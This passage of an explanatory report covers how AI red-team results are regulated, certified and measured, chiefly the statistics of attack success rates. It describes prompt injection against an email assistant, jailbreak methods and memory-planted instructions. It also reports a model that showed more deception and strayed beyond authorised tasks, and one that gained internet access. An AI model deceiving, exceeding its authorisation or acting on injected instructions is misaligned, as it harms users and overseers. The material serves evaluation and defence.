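Marks thinks the flexibility is a strength, because companies can become good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being useful once people treat it as a target. But flexibility also makes auditing harder, because two companies can both follow AI 200-2 and produce results that nobody can compare. Objectives can also be as lenient as the thresholds that providers choose under the EU's AI Act, so an auditor has to examine the objectives as critically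 as the results.

Two more recent NIST drafts cover related problems. In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a new version of its attack taxonomy, now focused on agents (systems that can act through other software). It provides terms for attackers' goals, knowledge and capabilities, and NIST intends it to inform later guides on assessing security. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces another draft from the same month, which covers uplift, or how much a system increases what a person can do. Uplift helps to show how serious a successful jailbreak would be, but it doesn't measure how often jailbreaks succeed.

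In August 2026, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had not published it. Outside auditors cannot use the framework as a criterion while it remains unpublished.

### What California and New York require

Two state laws require some of this documentation, but only from developers of very large models and mainly for extreme risks. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its testing duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue.

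These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, what thresholds they use, how they use outside assessors and how they review the results before deciding to release a model. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of third-party involvement. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the omissions where possible and keep the full information for five years.

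A catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of several specified ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Jailbreak tests on weapons questions would often be relevant to assessing this risk, unlike an attack that makes an email assistant leak a salary list. The law lets developers choose their own thresholds. It doesn't require them to report an attack success rate, or to say how many attempts were allowed if they do report one. Developers can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for making a false statement about catastrophic risk or failing to follow their published framework.

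The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further on test records. It would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the procedure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish a framework and make disclosures when they release a model. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

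The change matters to anyone who wants to check a result, because a published summary could say that outside experts found a model's safeguards adequate without giving the goals, attempts and judge needed to repeat their work. A developer that wants its evidence to stand up to later scrutiny should still keep a record detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

### What a certificate proves

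Outside these laws, customers often ask suppliers for a certificate. Depending on what the auditor checked, a certificate can prove that the company has a testing process, that a test took place, or that the system achieved a particular result.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is mainly about process. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects problems. One control in the standard's annex is to define and document how the organisation verifies and validates its systems, and the criteria for doing so. A certification body then examines records and interviews staff, and carries out yearly follow-up audits in a cycle that usually lasts three years.

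Suppose the company with the email assistant decided beforehand to accept an ASR of up to 10% of goals, then tested the assistant, recorded 6% and had the right manager approve the result. The auditor could find that this conforms to the standard. If the limit had been 2%, the company could still conform by recording the failure and dealing with it properly. The certificate is evidence that the company is likely to run tests and act on the results, but a customer can't judge from it how well the assistant resists attack.

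ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard on the security of AI models and systems from late 2025, is more demanding about testing. *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) summarises it for HackerOne, which sells red teaming. Developers must test a system's security before release, and the organisations that operate it are expected to test again before deployment. The tests cover misuse, manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information. A major update counts as a new release for security purposes, so earlier test results do not automatically apply to it. Organisations must also publish a policy explaining how outsiders can report vulnerabilities.

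Auditors have to distinguish the standard's mandatory provisions, which use the word "shall", from its recommendations, which use "should". Woolslayer says that the standard encourages independent testers, but this is weaker than requiring them, and his employer would benefit if customers treated the two alike. Evidence under the standard would include dated test reports for the version in use and proof that the company tested again after major changes. This evidence shows that tests took place, which a management-system certificate does not. Someone still has to judge whether 12 successes in 200 would be acceptable. EN 304 223 is also separate from the drafts meant to support the EU's AI Act, and following it does not by itself satisfy that law.

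AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance. Certification lasts a year and includes a review of policies and technical controls. Third parties must also test the agent's resistance to adversarial inputs, including prompt injection, at least every three months. For a product whose underlying model changes several times a year, quarterly tests provide much better evidence than a single test before launch.

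Insurance gives the company behind AIUC-1 a reason to care about real failures, because underwriters lose money when insured systems cause expensive ones. But the company also earns more if more products qualify, so it has a reason to keep certification achievable. A buyer should ask for the test report behind the certificate and find out which result would have led to refusal, because without a stated failing result, even a quarterly test shows only that someone looked for problems.

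The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly feed into credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance decisions. It recommends that NIST's guidance address certification and readers without technical training. An insurer who sees "6%" on a form, for example, may have no contact with the testers who could explain the figure.

### What a red-team report should contain

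The testers' own report usually provides the most detailed evidence. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026) divides an exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It covers models, applications and agents, and emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes.

Those two aims largely determine what the report has to include. To make an outcome measurable, the report must give the facts behind any success rate, such as the version attacked, the number of attempts allowed and the rule for counting successes. For someone else to reproduce a finding, it must also give the exact input, the material and tools available to the system, and the evidence of success.

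The other phases cover facts that a success rate leaves out. An attack surface map lists the places where an attacker could get material into the system. If the email assistant also reads calendar invitations but the testers attacked only emails, the map will show that they missed an entry point. Persistence concerns whether an attacker can keep a foothold, for example by planting an instruction in an assistant's long-term memory that affects later conversations. An attack that lasts for weeks counts the same towards the ASR as one that ends with the conversation.

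If the company blocks the 12 emails that worked and the testers resend the same 12, all of them may fail because a filter recognises the old wording. A better retest would also include new emails aimed at the same goals. The report should keep the original result alongside the new one and state which describes the system now in use.

### Turning the result into a business risk

An internal risk committee has to compare an attack on an AI email assistant with fires, lawsuits and failing suppliers. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a draft guide, SP 800-221r1, on making such comparisons. Under the draft, organisations should express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms that executives can compare with other risks.

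An attack success rate is only one of the numbers needed for this. Suppose that criminals make 50 serious attempts a year to redirect a payment through the assistant, that 6% get the assistant to propose a false change, that employees wrongly approve one in ten of these proposals and that each fraud costs $80,000:

50 × 0.06 × 0.1 × $80,000 = $24,000 a year.

Only the 6% comes from the attack test, and even that may be the wrong figure to use, because it is an average over 200 goals, most of them unrelated to payments. The committee would need the rate for payment goals alone. Real attackers would also favour whichever method worked best, and if their success rate were 30%, the expected loss would rise to $120,000. The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumptions matter most. Halving the employees' error rate, for example, would reduce the expected loss as much as halving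 the attack success rate.

### How banks check their models

Other companies can borrow from banks' long tradition of internal review. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, meaning the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a wrong or misused model. The guidance was written with statistical models in mind, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay.

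The central idea was "effective challenge", which meant that a model should be questioned by people with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get it changed. Validators were generally not supposed to be the model's developers or users, and they were supposed to have no stake in whether it passed. They examined its design and assumptions, monitored it in use and compared its outputs with actual outcomes. If they found a weakness, the bank could limit how staff used the model. Material changes also needed validation, and the records were supposed to let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it worked and where it failed. Banks also had to validate vendor products, even when the vendor kept some details secret.

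US supervisors replaced this guidance in April 2026 with a version that keeps the principle of independent challenge but excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026) has since produced a separate framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI in areas such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. It covers extensions to model risk management, testing, documentation and auditability, cybersecurity, vendors, performance monitoring, and internal audit and independent challenge. It also sorts uses into risk tiers, so an assistant that can move money should face closer review than one that drafts meeting notes.

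If a bank applied these principles to the email assistant, the product team could run its own attacks, but a separate validator would choose some of the goals, check a sample of the judge's decisions and see every round of results. The validator might approve the assistant for summarising mail but forbid it to access payment records. The approval would apply to a particular model, system prompt and set of tools, and changing any of these would require at least a partial retest.

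A bank can check a model by comparing predicted loan defaults with actual ones. This approach works less well for attacks on AI systems, because attackers change their methods to defeat a model far more often than borrowers do. Past attacks are therefore a weaker guide to future ones, and a year without a known incident is little evidence that a system is secure. Validators of AI systems need to repeat adversarial tests with new methods as well as monitor performance.

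### Release decisions at AI laboratories

AI laboratories face the same question earlier, when they decide whether a new model is ready for anyone to use. OpenAI described a stricter version of its process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

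Separate reviews make sense because the threat model changes at each step, so evidence that was sufficient for one step may be irrelevant to the next. During research, the main concern may be whether the model can get out of its test environment. Once staff use it, the model may have access to company code and documents. After release, millions of people outside the company can try to jailbreak it.

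OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That claim is easier to audit than a general statement that the model is secure, because a reviewer can issue halt orders under different conditions, time how long the output takes to stop, and compare the slowest result with the limit.

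A safety case can still be weak if the people who write it also approve it. Banking practice suggests asking who may challenge the safety case, whether they can see unfavourable results and whether they can delay a release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases, so the reviews have some effect.

The clearest example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, even when nobody is attacking it. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

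OpenAI gave up a planned commercial release because of an internal test result, which is stronger evidence of a working review than a written policy would be. But the decision does not measure how well the model resisted jailbreaks or prompt injection, and Jain's statement omits both the standard and the size of the shortfall. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. To judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, a reviewer would need both models' results on the same tests, measured against the same standard.

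## What an attack success rate measures

A reviewer comparing attack success rates for two models, or for two suppliers' products, needs to know whether the lower rate belongs to the safer system. In a position paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the rates often don't show this. They begin by comparing the rates with results from medical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the people in the trial. To conclude that the new treatment is better, we must also assume that other patients would respond in the same way, and that three-year survival is a fair test of a treatment that might have serious side effects.

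The email assistant's 12 successes in 200 likewise describe 200 goals that testers tried, while the company wants to know about emails that nobody has sent yet. Chouldechova and colleagues call the quantity it is after the attack success probability, and treat the ASR as an estimate of it. Four choices determine what that probability means:

- The success criteria state exactly which outcomes count as a success for the attacker.
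- The goal distribution states which forbidden outcomes matter and how much weight each one gets. A list made up mostly of salary disclosures measures something different from a list made up mostly of payment fraud.
- The attack conditions cover the attacker's knowledge, access, resources and methods.
- The combination rule turns the results of several attempts at a goal into one verdict on that goal.

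Testers then replace the ideal versions of these choices with things they can run. A judge stands in for the success criteria, and a finite list of goals stands in for the distribution. This gives two separate quantities:

*a* (attack success probability) = the chance that the attacker achieves a goal picked at random from the goal distribution

ASR = goals the judge counts as achieved ÷ goals tested

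The goal distribution is probably the hardest choice to defend, because nobody has complete data on what attackers will want from an email assistant. A company can still state the weights it used. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. Similarly, the 6% applies only to the 200 goals tested until someone shows that they resemble the attacks the company expects.

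### Two conditions for a fair comparison

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of two attack success rates is meaningful if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate is a sound estimate of its own probability (measurement validity).

Attack tests can mislead when they compare different kinds of risk. If a model fails on 30% of requests about adult content and 10% of requests about hate speech, its hate-speech safeguards may be stronger, or the hate-speech requests may have been weaker attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. A larger sample would not solve the problem, just as a medical study that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would lack conceptual coherence even with a million patients. Comparing the two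 failure rates would make sense if both sets of requests reflected what users really type, because the rates would then show how often each failure occurs in use.

A precise measurement can be useless. Testers could define a harmful response as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and count those responses without error, but the count would have no bearing on safety.

### Repeated attempts

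The combination rule can change a rate more than any improvement in the attack. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* = 0.01, an attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding in one attempt and about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

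The number 392 comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues of Llama 2 13B Chat, an openly available model from Meta. Their method left each harmful request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. They collected eight answers under each of 49 combinations of settings, for a total of 392 answers per request. A scoring program picked the most promising answer, and a judge ruled on it. They compared this with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that appends a string of characters to the request and refines the string over 500 steps. For GCG they collected a single answer, using the final string. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

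The 0.89 is close to an estimate of how often at least one of 392 answers would succeed, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single answer would. Both are reasonable to measure, but the gap between them is not evidence that either method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries too, using strings from 392 of its 500 steps. They reran the experiment and attribute the higher rate to the combination of many tries and more random settings, rather than to the settings alone.

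The formula gives the chance of success for a single goal, and putting the average success rate for a whole test into it can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose two assistants are each tested once against 200 goals, and the average success probability is 1% for both. With the first assistant, every goal has a 1% chance of success on each attempt. With the second, two goals succeed every time and the other 198 never do. An attacker who makes 392 attempts per goal would achieve about 98% of the goals against the first assistant but still only 1% against the second.

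*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the probability of success varies across goals, then uses that estimate to predict the effect of more attempts. From 100 attempts per goal, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Which of two attacks succeeds more often can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly altered letters had a lower success rate than a trained attack model on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

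The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating that input doesn't help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account the provider blocks after three failures will do worse.

The term "attack success rate" is also used for other ways of combining attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds, so the rate falls as the number of attempts grows. Over ten attempts, an attack that works 90% of the time would score nearly 100% under the usual rule, which requires only one success, and about 35% under this one. The stricter rule is useful for measuring how reliable an attack is, but a supplier could use it to make a weak product look strong.

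Some testers try several attack templates and report only the success rate of the best one, while others count a goal as achieved if any template achieves it. Suppose one template achieves 8 of 200 goals and a second achieves 8 different ones. The first method gives a rate of 4%, and the second gives 8%, which is what an attacker using both templates would achieve. Chouldechova and colleagues found published studies using the label "Top-1" for both calculations.

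### Test prompts that ask for nothing forbidden

Even with a sensible combination rule, a rate can be invalid because of the prompts the testers used. For a large comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from providers' usage policies. They reported that attacks in the political activities category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly banned such activities.

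Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political prompts with the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. That version prohibited, among other things, generating campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They found that complying with one prompt would clearly break the policy, while seven prompts were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

Many of the prompts began with "Can you", so a model could reasonably take them as questions about its abilities. Chu and colleagues published Llama 3's answers as examples. When one of the harmless prompts asked for help producing many social media posts for a campaign, without naming the campaign or its issues, Llama 3 asked for more details. When a borderline prompt asked for persuasive scripts for calling constituents, the model supplied a template so generic that it would hardly persuade anyone. Llama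 3 refused the one clear violation, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

A model that refused that one prompt and answered the other nine could receive an ASR of 90% without clearly breaching the policy. Reasonable people could classify some of the borderline prompts differently, particularly because the policy also forbade "facilitating" banned activities. But if readers have to decide how to classify a prompt before they can tell whether an answer was harmful, the testers did not define their success criteria well enough.

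An outsider can quickly check for this problem by looking at the success rate with no attack. In Chu and colleagues' study, between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts, depending on the model, counted as successes when the testers typed them in unchanged. A figure that high could mean that the models had poor safeguards, or that many prompts were harmless, like the one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Reading 20 or 30 of the prompts would usually show which explanation is right.

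Goals that the test setup makes impossible can also lower the rate. If the test mailbox contained no salary list, no attack could have made the email assistant reveal one. Suppose 80 of the 200 goals were impossible in this way. Excluding them would raise the rate from 6% (12 of 200) to 10% (12 of 120). Goals that fail because the real product lacks the necessary permission should stay in the count, because the safeguard worked.

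### Errors by the judge

Besides missing real successes, a judge can make the opposite mistake and count a failed attack as a success. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge catches. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failures that it wrongly counts. A fraction *a* of the goals are real successes, and the remaining 1 − *a* are failures, so the rate the judge reports will on average be:

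expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Take a system with a true rate of 2% and a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%:

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067

In a test of 1,000 goals where 20 attacks really succeed, the judge would catch 18 of them and wrongly count 49 failed attacks as successes. The report would show a success rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Nearly three-quarters of the reported successes would be mistakes, even though the judge is right about 95% of the time. Failed attacks are so much more common than successful ones that the judge's false alarms outnumber the real successes it catches.

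This judge's errors inflate the measured rate when the true rate is below one in three and lower it when the true rate is above that, so a well-defended system looks worse than it is and a very weak one looks better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the point at which the bias changes direction.

More attempts per goal make it more likely that the judge will wrongly record a success. Suppose the judge counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, its mistakes are independent, and the assistant never gives way. With ten attempts per goal, the judge would report success on 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of the goals, which is more than the 6% in the running example. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives this as one reason why attacks that generate many answers can look stronger than they are. When the judge has counted only 12 successes, a person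 can read them all and remove the false ones, but this does not find real successes that the judge missed.

### Correcting for the judge

If testers know the judge's two error rates, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

(0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Testers obtain the judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of responses. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty from this sample in the margin of error for the final rate.

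*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same algebra to convert an acceptance limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate the judge reports. If the company can accept a true rate of 2%, the equivalent limit for the judge above is 6.7%, before any allowance for chance. A company that applied its 2% limit directly to this judge's results would almost certainly reject a system whose true failure rate was within the limit.

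The correction is very sensitive to the false positive rate (FPR) when attacks rarely succeed. If the FPR estimated from the human labels were 4% instead of 5%, the corrected rate in the example would rise from 2% to 3.1%. If it were 6%, the corrected rate would fall to 0.8%.

A poor judge makes the problem much worse, because the formula divides by the difference between TPR and FPR. For a judge that catches 30% of real successes and wrongly counts 20% of failures as successes, underestimating the FPR by one percentage point can raise the corrected figure to about 11% when the true rate is 2%. When the TPR and FPR are equal, the judge is as likely to flag a failure as a success, so its verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore requires the TPR to exceed the FPR for the correction to apply.

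The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. If the ASR measured with the judge that has a 5% FPR is 3%, the corrected rate is −2.4%. Testers usually replace a negative figure with zero, but that zero isn't evidence that no attack can succeed. The FPR estimate may be too high, or the judge may have made fewer mistakes than usual by chance.

A reported rate of zero is also misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges that check AI agents handling transactions and miss most of the agents' defects. If such a judge reports no failures, scaling up its count to correct for missed failures still gives zero. The paper concludes that nobody can put a limit on the true rate without independent human labels. In an attack test, people therefore have to read some of the responses the judge passed as safe, as well as the ones it flagged.

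Testers also go wrong when they measure the judge's errors on one system and apply them to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the same judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each system, so the measured rates average 46% for one and 60% for the other.

Correcting both models' results with shared error rates can increase the distortion. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a margin of error that excluded a tie. These were exam answers, not attacks, but an attack test using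 the same correction could go wrong in the same way. Using the same formula with separate error rates for each model avoided the confidently wrong result, but the margin of error was too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim when the judge is this poor, rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

### Comparing two suppliers

Suppose two suppliers offer a company an email assistant. Supplier A reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 4% of goals, and supplier B reports 9%. Supplier A's testers made one attempt per goal, while supplier B's made up to ten.

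If every goal in A's test had a 4% chance of success on each attempt, ten independent attempts per goal would achieve about 34% of the goals. If 4% of the goals always succeeded and the rest never did, ten attempts would still achieve only 4%. A's rate with ten attempts per goal, as in B's test, is somewhere between 4% and 34%. B's 9% is within that range, so the company can't tell which assistant resists attack better, even if the tests were otherwise the same.

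If B's testers recorded the result of each first attempt, the company could calculate B's rate for one attempt and compare it with A's 4%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of ASR are often ambiguous, and that problems like this often can't be fixed afterwards unless testers kept very detailed logs. Before testing starts, a buyer should ask in the contract for the result of every attempt at every goal.

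The company would also need to know the attack goals used in each test. If A tested jailbreaks and B tested indirect injections, only B's result would be relevant to attacks by email, even though B's ASR is higher. For each product, the company should ask how often the judge missed real successes and how often it counted failed attacks as successes, how many human labels were used to estimate those error rates, and whether the supplier has already corrected the ASR for those errors.

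Commissioning one test for both products would remove many of these differences, but the comparison could still be invalid. If one supplier had trained its model on the test's published prompts, that product would do better on the test than against new attacks. The procedures also don't always have to match. A company that works in English and French needs different test emails in each language, but should apply the same definition of a successful attack to both.

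The attacks should also separate strong products from weak ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a supplier's product, the odds that the product is safe rise ninefold. If the attack instead succeeds against 85% of safe systems, a failure raises those odds by a factor of only 1.5. The success rate against unsafe systems is the same in both cases, so a supplier can't show that surviving its test attacks means much just by advertising how powerful they are. Kaur's figures are illustrative, and a buyer would rarely know the real ones, but it can ask how often the same attacks succeeded against other products.

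Chouldechova and colleagues concede that red teaming done to find examples does not need any of this measurement. Kaur adds that a harmful output that testers can reproduce shows that the system can produce it, but testers who look for a rare failure and don't find it learn almost nothing about whether some other attack could cause it.

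## How much testing supports a claim of low risk

The email assistant's attack success rate was 6% (12 of 200 goals), but another 200 goals would probably have given a different rate. A confidence interval expresses this chance variation as a range. If the test were repeated many times and a 95% interval calculated each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. The calculation starts with the standard error (SE), a measure of how much the rate typically varies from one draw to another:

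SE = √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of goals) = √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 200) = 0.017

95% interval = 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.017, or about 2.7% to 9.3%

This formula works badly for small tests and for rates near zero. With no successes, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate. For 12 successes in 200, the Wilson interval is 3.5% to 10.2%.

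Intervals also show how far apart the two readings of the EU AI Act's "probabilistic thresholds" can be. If attackers achieve exactly 2 of 200 goals against the CV tool, it meets a 1% limit on the tested goals, but the 95% upper limit on the underlying rate is 3.1%. (This upper limit is one-sided, because the only concern is how high the rate could be.)

### When no attack succeeds

Auditors often receive a report in which every attack failed. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

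(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small drug trials and warns against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a small group of patients had no side effects. For more than about 30 attacks, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of attacks, a shortcut called the rule of three.

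| Independent goals, none achieved | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

A claim of "below 1%" needs at least 299 independent goals with no successes, and "below 0.1%" needs at least 2,995. These limits count only the successes that the judge detects, so if the judge misses some, the true limit is higher.

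A test with no failures is weak evidence of low risk if a system that sometimes fails would probably pass it too. Kaur calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of showing no failures on 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests.

Testers can still claim "below 1%" with one success, but they need to try 473 goals instead of 299. With two successes, they need 628. They have to choose one of these plans beforehand. If they try 299 goals, see one success and only then add another 174, a system with a true rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing, because it gets a second opportunity.

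The chance that a system is safe depends partly on what the auditor believed before the test, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance of safety. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, and who judges wrongly releasing the worse system to be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. This regulator would need 915 clean results before approving release. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, it would need 9,204.

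Showing that a fix has worked takes even more testing. Kaur calculates that a company would need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Miller recommends giving both versions the same questions and analysing the differences question by question, which usually reduces the uncertainty without extra testing.

### Why near-copies add little

These sample sizes assume that the result of one attack gives no information about the next. Testers often break this assumption by writing several variants of the same email, changing only the names or the tone. If a filter blocks the first variant, it will probably block most of the others.

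The design effect measures how much information the repetition costs. With *m* variants per goal and a correlation of ρ between results for the same goal (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree):

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

For 100 goals with 10 variants each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 1,000 tests carry about as much information as 270 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 3.7).

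Suppose all 1,000 attacks failed. Treating them as independent gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate, while applying the rule of three to 270 tests gives 1.1%. Kaur warns that the second calculation is only a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which some goals are easier to achieve than others. With the same correlation, that model gives a limit of about 0.7%.

When every attack fails, the results are all the same, so the company can't use them to estimate the correlation between variants. It would have to use another test in which some attacks succeeded, perhaps on an earlier version. It would be simpler to count goals instead of emails. If attackers achieved none of 100 goals with ten variants each, the upper limit is 3% of goals for that number of attempts, whatever the correlation.

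Similarly worded prompts can produce different results. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had an AI model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, one paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%. Testers should therefore measure the correlation between results on related prompts where they can. Miller did this for three sets of exam-style questions that came in related groups, and found that accounting for the groups made the standard error between 1.1 and 3 times as large.

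A report must also state what it counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had collected five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card did not give the number of harmful responses. A reader can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that drew a harmful response (0.33% to 3.09%), but not for the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

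### What NIST AI 800-3 proposes

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy as its performance on all similar questions.

If the company wants to know only how its assistant handles the 200 listed goals, the remaining uncertainty comes from the assistant's own randomness, and enough repeated runs would almost remove it. If it wants to know about the wider population of goals, the choice of those 200 adds uncertainty that reruns can't remove. In an example of Miller's, asking each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but even unlimited repetition reduces it by only two-thirds, and reducing it further requires more questions.

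Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model. A simple version for attack tests would be:

log-odds of success on goal *i* = overall level + effect of goal *i*

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The goal effects are typically modeled as random draws from a bell curve, and fitting the model to the results gives estimates of both the overall level and how much the goals differ in difficulty.

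They tried this on 22 leading language models and three sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the mixed models gave averages similar to those from simpler methods, but narrower intervals for generalised accuracy. Some pairs of language models may differ clearly on the listed questions but not on the wider population of questions. The estimates also showed patterns that an average hides. On one set of science questions, for example, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Red teams may be no better at guessing which of their own attacks are hard to resist, so weighting goals by such guesses would be unwise.

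The narrower intervals depend on two extra assumptions, that the equation describes the data reasonably well, which evaluators can partly check, and that the listed items resemble a random draw from the wider population. Red teams usually pick their goals by hand, so the second assumption is harder to defend for attacks than for exam questions. If no attack succeeded on any goal, a mixed model can't estimate how goals differ without results from other systems on the same goals.

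### From a small test to millions of uses

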